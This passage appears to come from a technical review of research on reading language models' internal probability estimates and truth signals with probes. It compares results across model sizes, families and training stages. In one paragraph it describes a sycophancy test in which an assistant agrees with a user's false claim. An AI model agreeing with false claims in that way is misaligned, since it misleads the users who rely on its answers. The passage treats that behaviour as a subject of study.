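Llama-3.1-8b estimates dice probabilities poorly, but that matters less if the aim is to recover the model's own estimate, errors included, instead of the true probability. A probe might recover inaccurate estimates as faithfully as accurate ones. The three views disagree partly because they differ on which of these a probe is meant to recover.

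Trying to recover a model's own estimate assumes that the model has one, meaning a number or spread of numbers behind all its answers about the same event. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 10% in one answer and acts as though it were 40% in the next. A probe could reproduce either answer without recovering anything we should call the model's estimate.

### Why a predictor might hold an estimate

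The idea that language models hold such estimates predates the dice study. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, started from a question about prediction: how much of a sequence must a network keep in order to predict the next item as well as possible? It needs only a summary s for which

p(next item | whole sequence) = p(next item | s).

One of their datasets uses repeated flips of a coin with an unknown bias. Before any flips, a Beta(2, 8) distribution describes which biases are likely, with an average chance of heads of 0.2. After n flips with k heads, the best probability for heads on the next flip is (2 + k)/(10 + n). Seven heads in 20 flips give 9/30, or 0.30, whatever order they came in. The network therefore needs only the two counts or something equivalent, such as the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each possible bias given the flips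 so far.

Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from processes like this one, then trained linear probes to recover the correct posterior from the activations. The transformers had three layers and activations of 128 numbers. In one test, a hidden state with four possible values changed from step to step and influenced which symbol came next. The probe recovered the posterior over the next state with 91% accuracy. Accuracy was 53 to 87% for related targets, or for the same target read one step later.

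In another test, the transformer saw points drawn from one of 784 possible rectangles. The probe identified the right rectangle 87% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. With rectangles of uneven widths, which made the task harder, the figures fell to 66% and 88.5%.

The networks didn't seem to store the whole sequence. On series of random numbers, a probe at the tenth number recovered that number almost perfectly and the average of all ten well, but it recovered the first nine numbers only roughly.

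These results show that training on prediction alone can produce an internal estimate. But the mathematical argument applies to a perfect predictor and does not establish what an imperfect one represents. The probes were also trained to predict the correct posterior rather than the network's own, so when accuracy falls from 87% to 66%, the network's estimate may have become worse or harder to read. Determining which happened requires a probe trained on the model's own estimates.

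### Reading a model's own forecast

Piskorz and colleagues used this kind of target, training probes to predict the distribution of 100 sampled continuations of each number series. The values ranged from thousandths to thousands, so the probe first predicts a power of ten and then a value at that scale, representing 347 as 3.47 × 10². An ordinary neural-network probe without this step had about 50% larger errors when predicting the mean.

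To recover the spread of the samples, they trained probes to predict quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of the samples fall below. For a quantile τ, a prediction q and a sample y, the loss is

max(τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y)).

With τ = 0.9, each sample above q adds 0.9 per unit of distance to the loss, and each sample below adds 0.1. Raising q slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit for every sample above it and increases it by 0.1 per unit for every sample below. The total loss is lowest when nine samples lie below q for every one above. This training doesn't use the true next value of the series.

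The table gives mean squared errors on series with values between −1 and 1. The last column gives the error of the number a model writes when the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

| Model | Mean | Median | Highest-scoring output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
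| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.020 |

Guessing the average of the series gave errors at least five times as large for the mean. The intervals were also accurate. For Phi-3.5-mini on the same series, intervals meant to contain 50%, 90% and 95% of the model's samples contained about 50%, 89% and 94%. On series with values up to 10,000, they contained 47%, 87% and 94%. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the 90% intervals contained between 90% and 92% of the samples at every scale.

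The differences between models are small and don't follow size, since the internals of the 3-billion-parameter Llama are about as easy to read as those of the 8-billion one. Llama-2, the oldest of the five, has the lowest errors, but it splits numbers into single-digit tokens and the researchers restricted its output to numbers, which may have made its internals easier to read.

Llama-2 predicted the next value more accurately on this task than a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method. The mean of its samples had an error of 0.0555 against the true value, compared with 0.0717 for the Gaussian process. The result therefore doesn't show that a probe can accurately recover the estimates of a model that forecasts badly. A better test would compare the probe's accuracy on series the model forecasts well with its accuracy on series the model forecasts badly.

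The probe might also be doing some of the forecasting itself, since it is nonlinear and takes 32,768 numbers from eight layers of Llama-2 as input. Its predictions were much closer to the model's mean forecast (an error of 0.006) than that forecast was to the truth (0.0555), which is some evidence that it recovers the model's forecast. But part of the larger error comes from unpredictable noise in the series, so an independent forecaster might also land closer to the model than to the truth. Predicting one model's samples from another model's activations, as Ashuach and colleagues did with errors on factual questions, would show how much of the information is the model's own.

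The probes worked less well on unfamiliar data. With real series from 31 datasets, their 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's samples when training had included other series from the same datasets. That share fell to 82% for datasets left out of training and to 68% when all the training series were artificial.

These probes recover a model's distribution of answers to one prompt. Even an erratic model has such a distribution for every prompt, so recovering it accurately doesn't show that the model would give similar answers if someone asked the question another way.

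### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether models' answers agree across different ways of asking, using only the models' behaviour. Nine models judged 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

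Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, a range or a point on a verbal scale. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. For 12 of these decisions, the prompt gave a threshold as a probability, as the relative severity of two kinds of mistake, or as a bet.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a single latent belief, z, to a model's answers about each case. For a yes-or-no decision j, the formula is

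ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = αⱼ + βⱼ · ln(z / (1 − z)).

The slope βⱼ, which must be positive, determines how sharply the decision responds to the belief. Together with αⱼ, it also determines the belief at which yes and no are equally likely. The numerical probabilities the model writes vary around z itself, which sets the scale of z.

For example, suppose a model writes 0.25 for a patient's risk of kidney disease, recommends screening at a threshold of 20% and advises against it at 33%. A z of 0.25 fits all three answers. The next question offers a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, so it is worth taking if the chance of disease is above 10%. If the model applies that threshold sharply, with β = 3 and α = 6.6, the right-hand side is 6.6 + 3 × (−1.1) = 3.3, and the model should accept the bet 96% of the time. With the same threshold but β = 0.5 and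 α = 1.1, the right-hand side is 0.55 and the model should accept only 63% of the time, so knowing its belief gives little idea of what it will do.

In the main test, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values, so guessing again scores 0.5. Concordance was about 0.80 to 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for the less capable ones, broadly in line with their scores on the Artificial Analysis index.

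They also compared the predictive power of one written probability with that of all the other answers together. If the other answers give a concordance of 0.90 and the written number alone gives 0.87, the number captures 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the predictive power above the 0.50 expected from guessing. This share was over 90% for the best models. In weak models, the latent belief was less predictive, and the written number was also a much poorer summary of it.

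Giving each case two latent numbers instead of one, or using more flexible curves, made almost no difference to the predictions. Weak models therefore don't seem to be switching between two stable estimates, and most of the variation that the single number doesn't explain looks like noise.

Weak models also showed framing effects, applying different thresholds to the same choice depending on how the prompt presented it. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form, though this might be risk aversion rather than an error. Smolin and Wilder plotted thresholds for three models, and these effects were largely absent in the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers suggest that even weaker models have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. If so, a reading from a weak model could rank events correctly,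 but there might be no correct way to convert that ranking into probabilities.

### What the answers can't settle

A behavioural test can't distinguish a model that has no estimate from one that reports its estimate badly. The smallest model that Villuri and colleagues studied answered YES to every logic question, although its margins ranked the conclusions well. Fitting a latent belief to those answers would recover no estimate. The decline that Smolin and Wilder found in weak models could also arise at the output step. Reading the models' activations on the same 16 questions would help show whether it does.

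Agreement between answers doesn't prove that the model stores a single estimate. Every prompt included an instruction to reason first, so a capable model might work out a similar probability from scratch each time. The answers could also agree because they all depend on one simple feature of the case. The risk of kidney disease rises steeply with age, so all 16 answers would look consistent even if the model based them only on the patient's age.

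The reasoning a model writes changes its estimate. For 30 cases in each domain, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning per case, then asked for a probability five times after each one. About half the variation among each model's 25 answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning it had written.

A probe at the end of the prompt can't explain any of the differences between the 25 answers. At best it can recover their average and spread, as Piskorz and colleagues did for number series. A probe that reads the activations after the reasoning could also explain the half of the differences that depends on the reasoning. A model that reasons may therefore have no single estimate for a question until it has finished reasoning.

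### Whether newer models' probabilities fit together

If a model's answers come from one estimate, its probabilities should also obey the rules of probability. Gemma's stated probabilities for dice obeyed them only roughly. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models.

*Latent Coherence* compares two routes to the same probability. In one item, a newspaper reports that a textile plant will not close. From its record, there is a 0.258 chance that the paper is careful and a 0.742 chance that it is careless. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore

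0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

In the study, the model estimates the overall probability and each of its parts in separate conversations. If a model answers 0.40 directly but its estimates of the parts combine to 0.31, it has two estimates of the same event.

Asking in three wordings shows which gaps between a model's two routes are only noise. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log odds, or about 6 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The part of the gap that persisted across wordings was 0.11 for GLM, with an interval that included zero, and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging several answers would therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency, but Gemini's two routes would still disagree. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, had the largest average gap (0.37), and GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest (0.08).

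More reasoning didn't bring more coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and had a larger gap. The kind of question mattered more. On the simpler problems that stated every number, all seven models were close to coherent. The gaps grew when the prompt described likelihoods in words or linked several claims together.

When the two routes disagree, neither is consistently more accurate. Where the gap between them was large, combining the parts came closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but 28% of the time for Haiku.

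Coherence scores can also make a confident model look more coherent than it is. Suppose one model gives a statement a probability of 0.99 and its negation 0.05, and another gives 0.50 and 0.54. Both pairs add up to 1.04, so they look equally coherent. But the confident model's answers imply odds of 99 to 1 and 19 to 1 for the statement, a much larger gap than the other model's 1 to 1 and about 0.85 to 1. *Latent Coherence* reduces this problem by measuring gaps in log odds and using only questions whose true answers lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

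*Beyond Calibration* checks for the problem by comparing Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on pairs where they gave the statement similar probabilities. Jev's average discrepancy fell by more than half, to 0.028, while the average for Qwen's first-token probabilities fell only slightly, to 0.257. Confidence alone therefore doesn't explain Jev's advantage over those probabilities.

Qwen's written probabilities are a clearer example of the danger, because about 70% of them were either 0.05 or 0.95. Whenever Qwen gives one of these to a statement and the other to its negation, the total is exactly 1, even if its judgment is no finer than yes or no. Only 12% of Qwen's written pairs had totals more than 0.1 away from 1, compared with 19% of Jev's, but those totals were much further off. A similar effect may have helped the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's tests. If those models have more extreme beliefs,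 fewer of their decisions fall near a threshold, and the rest are easy to predict.

### Next-token probabilities and explicit answers

A model's estimate might also come from the probability it gives to each way of continuing a text. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compares these probabilities with answers to multiple-choice questions. Its latest version covers ten open models with 14 to 235 billion parameters.

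One example prompt gives the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff inside and outside surgical wards, and the share of staff who work in those wards (18%). For a worker called Sam, whose ward is unknown, the chances are 14.6% for burnout, 10.5% for anxiety and 5.4% for depression. When the researchers asked for the chance that Sam has anxiety, Llama-3.3-70B put 99.96% on the correct option, 11%. When they gave it the same figures and the start of a sentence concluding which condition Sam most likely has, it put 99.08% on "anxiety", although burnout is more likely. In the explanation that followed, it calculated the correct figures for burnout and anxiety but repeated that anxiety was the most likely.

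The 99.08% means that Llama would almost always choose the wrong word, not that it puts Sam's risk at 99.08%. The sentence is also harder than the multiple-choice question, because it requires three weighted averages and a comparison before the model writes anything, while the question requires only one average. Part of the contrast may come from this difference in difficulty rather than from two conflicting estimates.

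The results of a simpler test with dice are harder to explain away. When the prompt described one roll of a fair die, Llama's next-token probabilities were close to 1/6 for every face. When the prompt also gave the result of an earlier roll, Llama's probability for rolling the same number again rose or fell, although the rolls are independent. Mondal and colleagues found similar effects in the other models. In a comparable test with coins, most models still answered explicit questions correctly when the prompt included an earlier flip, but their next-token predictions became much less accurate. One possible reason is that next-token probabilities describe how a text is likely to continue, and people who make up two dice rolls may avoid repeating a number.

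In *Beyond Calibration*, Qwen's first-token and written probabilities err in opposite directions. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but on average the first-token ones add up to 0.74 and the written ones to 1.05. Judged by its first-token probabilities, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Judged by its written ones, it accepted both in 47 pairs and rejected both in 10. The discrepancies also varied from item to item, so a fixed correction for each format would not remove them all.

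This makes it hard to choose what a probe should learn to predict. A probe trained on Qwen's first-token probabilities and another trained on its written ones could each predict its target accurately and still return different numbers for the same statement. Researchers need a reason other than accuracy to call either number Qwen's estimate.

### When a reading counts as the model's estimate

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions, each a matter of degree, for treating something inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

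The accuracy requirement applies only to questions that the model should be able to answer, given its training, so a reading from a model with poor estimates can still meet it. Suppose a model is right about the roll of one die and badly wrong about the sum of six. A faithful reading should be right about the one die and reproduce the model's mistakes about the six. If the reading were wrong about both, there would be little reason to think it was about dice at all. So even researchers who want only the model's own estimate need some questions that the model answers well, to confirm that the probe has found that estimate. This supports a version of the first view, in which the model's capability limits how well researchers can check a reading but not how good the reading can be.

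A probe's accuracy on familiar examples isn't enough to show that it has recovered the model's own estimate. Herrmann and Levinstein describe earlier tests of theirs in which probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When they added negated versions of the facts, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%.

To be coherent, the readings must obey the rules of probability at least approximately, stay the same when only the wording changes, and work for combinations such as "a 5 on the first roll and a 5 on the second". The autoencoder in the dice study learned from pairs of opposites, so its readings for combinations and rewordings would test coherence better than its readings for opposites.

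Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model's internals works across subjects. The number-series probes meet this condition only partly, because their intervals became less reliable on unfamiliar data. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite evidence that the direction separating true from false activations can differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities. They treat uniformity as a practical requirement, which better methods could make easier to meet.

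They were sceptical that researchers could find stable beliefs in a model's behaviour alone, partly because there is no obvious way to pay a model for an honest bet. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken that objection for the most capable models, whose answers fit together well without any payment. The objection still applies to weaker models, so evidence from activations matters more for them.

Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its answers. Testing this requires an intervention, such as altering Gemma's activations so that the probe's reading for rolling a 5 rises from 0.17 to 0.50, then asking about the roll in all the ways that Smolin and Wilder used. If only the written probability rose, the reading would be specific to that way of answering. If the decisions and bets also shifted to match, that would be good evidence that the probe had found an estimate the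 model uses across all these ways of answering.

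## How recovery varies with model size and family

Probes can usually tell true statements from false ones more accurately in larger models. Wu and Wei saw this trend in every model family and task they tested. But in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), probes trained for the closely related task of predicting whether a model knew a fact were less accurate on larger models. Both results could hold if larger models know more without their knowledge becoming easier for probes to detect, but the evidence for that explanation is mixed.

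### Truth probes in 20 models

The idea that truth is easier to read in larger models dates from 2023, when Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied several sizes of one model family in *The Geometry of Truth*. Wu and Wei extended the comparison to five families and designed a test that is harder to pass with shortcuts. They paired each true statement with a false one that differs only in the answer. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version replaces the army with the United States Marine Corps, which is the right answer for someone else. The test statements also cover kinds of fact that are absent from the probe's training data, so the probe can't pass just by learning which birthplaces are common answers.

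A classifier can still use some shortcuts. For example, it can reach an AUROC of 0.85 from spelling alone on statements about given names, such as the claim that Genichi Kawakami's given name is Angelo.

Wu and Wei trained probes with between 32 and a million labels. With a million labels and a probe that reads every layer at every token, the error (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.056 for the largest, with 72 billion. The errors for the seven sizes lie close to the curve

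E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22),

where N is the number of parameters in billions and E(N) is the error when labels are plentiful. The constant 0.15 is the predicted error for a model with 1 billion parameters, and the exponent sets how fast the error falls. Doubling the size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86.

A second formula covers probes with fewer labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N).

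D is the number of labels, and B is a constant that Wu and Wei fitted at 3,400. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. The last fraction is the share of the gap between guessing and E(N) that the probe has not yet closed. It is 1 with no labels and approaches 0 as labels accumulate.

For example, for a probe with 1,000 labels on a 7-billion-parameter model, E(N) is 0.098 and the remaining share is 3,400 / (3,400 + 2,646), or 0.562, so the predicted error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.562, or about 0.32. For a 72-billion-parameter model, E(N) is 0.059 and the share is 0.286, so the predicted error is about 0.18.

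This second formula is a rough guide, and its predictions are typically off by 0.03 and at most by 0.115. The 72B model reached an error of 0.15 with about 790 labels, a lower error than the formula predicts for 1,000. Even within one family, probabilities aren't always easier to recover from the larger model. The 7B model needed about 16,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15, while the 3B model needed 8,500.

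Probes on larger models need fewer labels, which is surprising because they have more weights to learn. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the number of weights grows from 21,504 to 655,360, while the number of labels needed to cover half the distance from guessing to E(N) falls from about 8,200 to 240. The difference between true and false statements must therefore be more prominent in the larger models' activations. A study with only 1,000 labels will also underestimate how much information small models contain.

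The size law predicts errors well for models much larger than those used to fit it. Across several tasks and two kinds of probe, curves fitted to the three smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted the errors for the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases. Predictions that assumed no improvement beyond 3B were that accurate in only 23% of cases. Wu and Wei also fitted formulas that allow the error to level off above zero, and found almost no sign of levelling off up to 72B.

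The choice of layer matters more for small models. When Wu and Wei trained probes on one layer at a time, the best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the network. Using the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 for the 0.5B model but by only 0.018 for the 72B model. A comparison that uses only the last layer will therefore exaggerate the benefit of size. Similarly, in the logic study, the probe's lead over the logit margin shrank between 0.6B and 8B. In both cases, larger models lose less of the information before it reaches the output.

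### Differences between families

The table below shows the truth results for the five families. The values in the error and label columns are for a model with 8 billion parameters, estimated from each family's fitted curves.

| Family | Models tested | Error after doubling size | Error at 8B | Labels to get halfway at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, up to 9B | × 0.76 | 0.057 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 4, up to 31B | × 0.79 | 0.072 | 440 |
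| Qwen2.5 | 7, up to 72B | × 0.86 | 0.094 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2, up to 32B | × 0.89 | 0.106 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3, up to 14B | × 0.93 | 0.086 | 510 |

The fitted error for Qwen3.5 at 8 billion parameters is about the same as the measured error for the 72B model from the older Qwen2.5 family. A change of family can therefore matter as much as a ninefold increase in size, which is a good reason to be careful with the dice comparison between Gemma and Llama.

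The slopes for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are uncertain. OLMo-3's is based on only two models, and slopes from neighbouring pairs of Qwen2.5 models range from × 0.67 to × 1.06. Slopes from three consecutive sizes of Qwen2.5 range from × 0.82 to × 0.93, which just includes Ministral-3's slope. The steeper slopes for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are better supported, because they fall outside the slopes Qwen2.5 gives over a similar range of sizes.

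The size of a mixture-of-experts model is ambiguous because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The one in the Qwen3.5 family has about 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. A single-layer probe had an error of 0.044 on this model. The family's curve gives 0.028 for an ordinary model with 35 billion parameters and 0.089 for one with 3 billion, so the error is somewhat closer to the value for the model's total size. One possible reason is that all the parameters can store facts, even those the model doesn't use for a given token.

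### Predicting what a model knows

Aijaz and colleagues collected 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, most of them obscure, and wrote a question about each in Arabic and in English. They asked each of five models every question eight times. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, and as unknown if fewer than 25% were. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language.

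For three of the models, they then trained linear probes on 5,000 facts, half known and half unknown, with equal numbers in each language. They left out the cases in between and used only unknown facts that the model had got wrong all eight times. Each probe reads one layer at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

| Model | Best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.953 |
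| Gemma-4-12B | 33 of 48 | 0.923 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 39 of 60 | 0.890 |

The controls rule out the simplest shortcuts. Probes on the layer before any processing scored about 0.5, as did probes trained on shuffled labels. Question length alone gave at most 0.58, and subject popularity at most 0.60. When the researchers compared only questions of similar length, the 31B model's result fell from 0.890 to 0.831. They report this figure only for that model, so it is unclear whether the decline with size would remain under the same control.

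With 5,000 facts, the sampling error in each AUROC should be about 0.005 or less, which is too small to explain drops of 0.03. But there are only three models, and the first two in the table differ in both size and family.

In the full set of facts, the models never produced the right answer in eight attempts to 91% to 98% of the questions marked unknown. Aijaz and colleagues take this as evidence that the models lack the knowledge rather than fail to retrieve it. Eight attempts are too few to be sure, because a model with a 5% chance of giving the right answer each time would still miss it in all eight about two-thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Gekhman and colleagues also found that a probe can sometimes pick out a right answer that a model never writes. Some "unknown" facts may therefore be weakly stored, and the share of such facts could differ between models.

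The study also found that the set of known facts varies between model families. It measured the overlap between two models' sets as the number of facts in both divided by the number in at least one. Between families, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts but only 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones. The overlap for unknown facts is high partly because most facts are unknown to every model. The low overlap for known facts means that two models with similar scores may have quite different sets of known facts, so a probe that works well on one model's facts may not show what can be recovered from another.

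### Labels set by the world and by the model

The probes in the two studies have different targets. One study's probes predict facts about the world, such as whether Bruce Darnell served in the army, so the labels are the same for every model. The other study's probes predict whether a particular model, such as Gemma-4-12B, has learned a fact. Those labels depend on the model's own answers and therefore vary from model to model.

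This could explain why size helps in one study but not in the other. Suppose a truth probe works perfectly on statements the model recognises as true or false, and gives the same middling score to all the rest. If the model recognises a share k of the statements, the probe error is

(1 − k)² / 2,

because a true and a false statement tie only when the model recognises neither, and AUROC counts a tie as half an error. On this simple account, the fall in Qwen2.5's error from 0.18 to 0.056 would mean that k rises from 40% to about 67%. The larger model's knowledge doesn't have to be any easier to read.

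The probe for known facts gets no such benefit. Aijaz and colleagues chose equal numbers of known and unknown facts for each model, so a model's extra knowledge doesn't affect the score. The number-series probes also had a target set by the model, and their accuracy didn't follow model size either, although the models ranged only from 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Neither paper tests this inference, and it explains only part of the conflict. If extra knowledge simply drops out, the probe for known facts should do equally well at every size, but it got worse.

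A change of family can't explain the whole decline, because Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B are in the same family. Wu and Wei tested base versions of these two models. On their fitted curve for Gemma-4, a truth probe's error is a little over a quarter lower at 31B than at 12B. In the known-or-unknown test, however, the error rose from 0.077 at 12B to 0.110 at 31B, an increase of more than 40%.

Wu and Wei's single-layer probe also improved with model size in every family and task, and on Gemma-4 it improved faster than the probe that reads all layers. So it isn't enough to say that larger models spread information over more layers, where a single-layer probe would miss it. Information about what the model knows might be spread across layers in a way that information about truth isn't, but there is no direct evidence for this.

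Harder cases are a more plausible cause of the decline. The share of Arabic facts that counted as known rose from 6.5% for Gemma-4-12B to 12.9% for Gemma-4-31B. The added facts are probably more obscure, and may be harder for a probe to separate from unknown facts. This could be tested by training probes for both models on only the facts that counted as known for both or for neither. If the probe for the 31B model then did as well as the one for the 12B model, the decline would come from the choice of facts.

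Wu and Wei's sycophancy task partly tests whether truth probes improve with model size because larger models have learned more facts. In this task, a user makes a claim, the assistant agrees, and the probe has to detect whether the claim is false. Wu and Wei kept only facts for which a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, had classified both the true and the false version correctly. If larger models gained only from having learned more facts, this restriction should have removed most of the gain. Instead, the gain was larger, with each doubling of model size multiplying the error by 0.75, compared with 0.86 for the unrestricted statements.

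That would be strong evidence against the explanation if the small model knew these facts, but it may have guessed many of them. Only 71,708 of the roughly 576,000 pairs in the truth dataset passed the filter. That is about 12%, while tossing a coin for each answer would pass 25%. The probe on the 0.5B base model also had an error just below 0.15 on these facts, which is high for facts the model supposedly knows. The result could therefore mean that larger models know more of these facts, or that they represent the same knowledge more clearly.

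### How a truth signal forms during training

Researchers can study knowledge while keeping model size fixed by following a model through training. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked why a model that only learns to predict text should separate true statements from false ones. They suggest that false statements tend to appear together, so a model that detects one false claim can better predict the next. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, two events from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as expected by chance.

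They tested the idea on short sequences made up of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are many possible attributes, knowing which case applies lowers the average surprise at the last attribute by

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ).

Knowing whether a sequence is true provides 1 bit of information when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even so, a one-layer transformer trained on the 99% version learned to separate true sequences from false ones. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could detect whether a sequence was true only after about 7,500.

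The researchers worked out how the separation arises in a simplified version of this network. If the attribute the network has stored for the subject matches the one in the text, the two largely cancel, leaving a shorter vector. The network then rescales its vectors to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect.

Pythia is a family of open models from EleutherAI, which released copies saved throughout training. Ravfogel and colleagues gave the 6.9B model groups of four factual statements in which the first three were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly, and how well a probe could distinguish true contexts from false ones.

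| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.759 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

The figures are noisy, since the untrained model's AUROC is not as close to 0.5 as it should be. Still, the probe clearly improves as the model learns facts, even though the number of parameters stays the same. The researchers found no sign that the rescaling step creates the truth signal in Pythia, so a large model probably creates it in another way. Any method seems to require some comparison with stored facts, because a model that has never learned where Darnell served has no basis for rejecting "the Marine Corps" as the answer.

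In this account, "truth" means whatever the training text usually states, so a probe on a larger model might give a common misconception a higher probability of being true than a probe on a smaller model would.

Wu and Wei found a similar improvement in OLMo-3-7B, where the error of a single-layer truth probe fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of training and 0.111 in the released model. Across the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, training the model to follow instructions also reduced the error, to between 0.60 and 0.87 times that of the base version. By the size law, even the smallest of these reductions is equivalent to almost doubling the number of parameters.

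These results suggest that size matters largely because bigger models learn more from their training. A bigger model with less training can have a higher error than a smaller one. After 15,000 steps, OLMo-3-32B had an error of 0.177, compared with 0.111 for the finished 7B model.

### Where size makes less difference

Some readings depend little on stored facts. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia models a list of six names with a word assigned to each, followed by distracting text, then asked for the word assigned to one of the names. The prompt contained everything needed for the answer. They tried to identify the right word with a linear probe on the middle layer. Random guessing among the six words would be right 17% of the time.

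For the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, the probe ended near that level. For those with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion, it reached 65% to 71%, with no clear advantage for the largest. This looks like a threshold followed by a plateau. Because this task has no further facts to store, the plateau fits the idea that truth probes keep improving with model size because larger models store more facts.

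The plateau may also come from the probe. In a second version of the experiment, with separate code and a layer chosen using separate questions, the probe for the 1.4B model was right 97% of the time. So the limit of about 70% doesn't come from what the model represents, and a probe on the middle layer may miss differences between the larger models. The study also reports that in another family, OLMo-2, the probe did worse on the 13B model than on the 1B model. The OLMo-2 results are weak evidence because the code isn't available and nobody can check how the researchers chose the layers.

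Ravulapalli and Chadha also examined the cases that Pythia-1.4B got wrong, using new wording for the test questions. A classifier trained on the final activation was right in 14% of these cases, and one trained on the model's scores for the possible answers was right in 18%. They detected no difference in how well the two predicted the answer. This is consistent with the output scores already containing most of what a probe can find, although neither classifier performed well on the new wording.

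Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict how hard a problem is. They scored the probes by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect. Two sets of difficulty labels came from human results in mathematics and programming competitions. A third came from how often language models solved school mathematics problems.

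| Problems | Source of difficulty labels | Best correlation | Gap to 1 after doubling size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (mathematics) | People | 0.88 | × 0.97 |
| Codeforces (programming) | People | 0.81 | × 0.96 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Language models | 0.58 | × 0.99 |

Recovery improves slightly with model size for the human labels and hardly at all for the others. The GSM8K labels come from other language models and are identical for all 60 models in the study, so they are as external as the human labels. The difference is therefore not a contrast between labels set by the world and labels set by the model being studied. The GSM8K labels may be noisier, which would limit the correlation for every model.

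Even with human labels, model size has a small effect compared with its effect on truth probes. A small model may recognise a hard problem that it cannot solve, because hard problems often look different from easy ones. If so, a predictor that uses only the problem's text should also do well.

On the programming problems, family and later training mattered more than size. The correlation was 0.757 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.698 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is nine times as large. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was 0.649 for the base version and 0.811 for the instruction-trained version.

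Lugoloobi and Russell also followed one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, as they trained it to solve mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a separate test rose from about 65% to 76%. Probes for human difficulty stayed stable or improved, while those for the GSM8K labels got worse in most layers. So as a model becomes more capable, probes for some quantities can improve while others get worse. This result comes from a single training run and would need repeating on other models.

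### Separating size from judging competence

These studies all measure how well a probe ranks or classifies cases, and none tests whether it recovers the right probability for an uncertain event. Difficulty is a matter of degree, but Lugoloobi and Russell score only how well the probe orders cases by difficulty. Researchers therefore can't use the size law to predict how accurately they could recover dice probabilities from a 72B model.

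Wu and Wei also don't report how well each model itself judges their statements, so we can't tell from their results whether larger models give better readings than smaller ones that judge the statements equally well.

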